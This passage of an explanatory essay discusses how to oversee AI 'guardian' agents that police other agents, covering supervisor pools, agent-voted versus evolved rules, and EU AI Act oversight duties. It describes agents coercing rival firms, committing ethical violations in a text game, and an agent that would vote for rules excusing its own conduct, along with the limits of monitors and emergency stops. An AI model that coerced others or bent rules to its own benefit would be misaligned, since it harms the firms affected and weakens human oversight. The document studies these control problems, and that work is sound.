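The method kept close to its targets, but the supervisors may have contributed less than the table suggests. Choosing the thorough repair at random for about 9 per cent of tasks, and the minimal one for the rest, would also give a 5 per cent rate of flawed repairs and solve about 13.5 per cent of tasks. The supervisors' advantage over this random choice is about two tasks in 300. The method also tracked its targets with a single supervisor, which suggests that the results come mostly from adjusting λ.

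In a text-based adventure game, the pool preserved performance better. With a 10 per cent target, it reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average game score fell from 54 to 49. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes such pools as consisting of "human or AI supervisors", but every supervisor in both experiments was a language model.

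A guardian would be harder to supervise than the repair agent. The system needs to learn which decisions caused harm, and at the dock it would often learn this only from a successful appeal. If a firm doesn't appeal, λ falls as though the suspension had been correct. The method also needs a harmless default, but refusing to suspend a real coercer leaves B exposed. The method limits only the average rate of harm, which can hide favouritism just as an overall catch rate can, so the owner would need to track the rate for each firm. Overman and Bayati consider the method unsuitable for very rare catastrophes.

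### Who writes the rules

All these arrangements enforce some rule, and whoever writes the rule can favour one side. The owner could write it alone, but G would then protect the dock's revenue as readily as it protects B. The agents could write it together, or the owner could search for rules that work well in simulations.

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared the last two methods in *Internal vs. External*. They put six GPT-OSS-120B agents into a grid world with shared building projects, a public goods game and a trading market. In some runs, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns. In others, they had to follow fixed rules that an automated search had evolved beforehand. In a third set of runs, they had no rules. The researchers scored each run on productivity, survival and harm.

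The evolved rules did best in the grid world and the public goods game, and neither method helped significantly in the market. The researchers then lowered the multiplier on the public goods game's common pot from 1.5 to 0.75, so every contribution wasted tokens. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't.

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Evolved rules |
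|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules went from performing best to performing worst as the game changed, while the agents that voted could see the current multiplier and adapt. A rule tuned to a crowded dock could similarly fail if a second dock opened and slots were no longer scarce.

Niranjani and colleagues also report that no group of deliberating agents proposed punishment in 30 runs. They conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members. That claim seems too broad, because one of the deliberated rules they quote sets a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. The agents did consider sanctions, but they never proposed letting players pay to punish one another. The study also used a single model and didn't examine coercion.

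The researchers suggest evolving a first set of rules and letting agents amend it. *AgentCity* is stricter. It lets agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for tasks, but only people can change the rules for judging agents, including the thresholds for freezing their activity. This seems right for the dock, because A would presumably vote for a definition of coercion that excluded whatever A was doing. The firms could vote instead, but eight of them could agree on a rule that harmed B. A published list of rights that no vote can remove, such as the right to complain about G, would limit what a majority could do.

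### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act may create a legal duty to supervise guardian agents. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The systems must also record events automatically. Because the Act requires the overseers to be human, a company can't meet the oversight requirement by putting a guardian agent in charge.

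These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Even then, G might not count as high-risk, because restraining two firms' scheduling software doesn't obviously match any use on the list. That could change if G's suspensions decided which drivers got work, since the list includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour.

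Even where the duty applies, its meaning is uncertain. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that people often confuse oversight with control, and that legal requirements for "human oversight" could write vague interpretations into law. A person who reads G's log once a month and a person who approves each suspension might both be called overseers, but only the second can stop a wrongful suspension before it takes effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when many agents interact quickly or act irreversibly. Switching G off would leave B unprotected, and a rollback cannot restore a slot whose time has passed.

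The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what the firms need. It requires online platforms to give users reasons for suspending their accounts, and to involve qualified staff in decisions on complaints. A private dock's booking system may fall outside that law too, but the owner can write the same duties into its contracts with the firms and with G's maker. The contracts could also cap penalties, give the auditor access to the logs and require compensation for wrongful suspensions. B's firm could then take a dispute to an ordinary court, where neither the owner nor G's maker chooses the judge.
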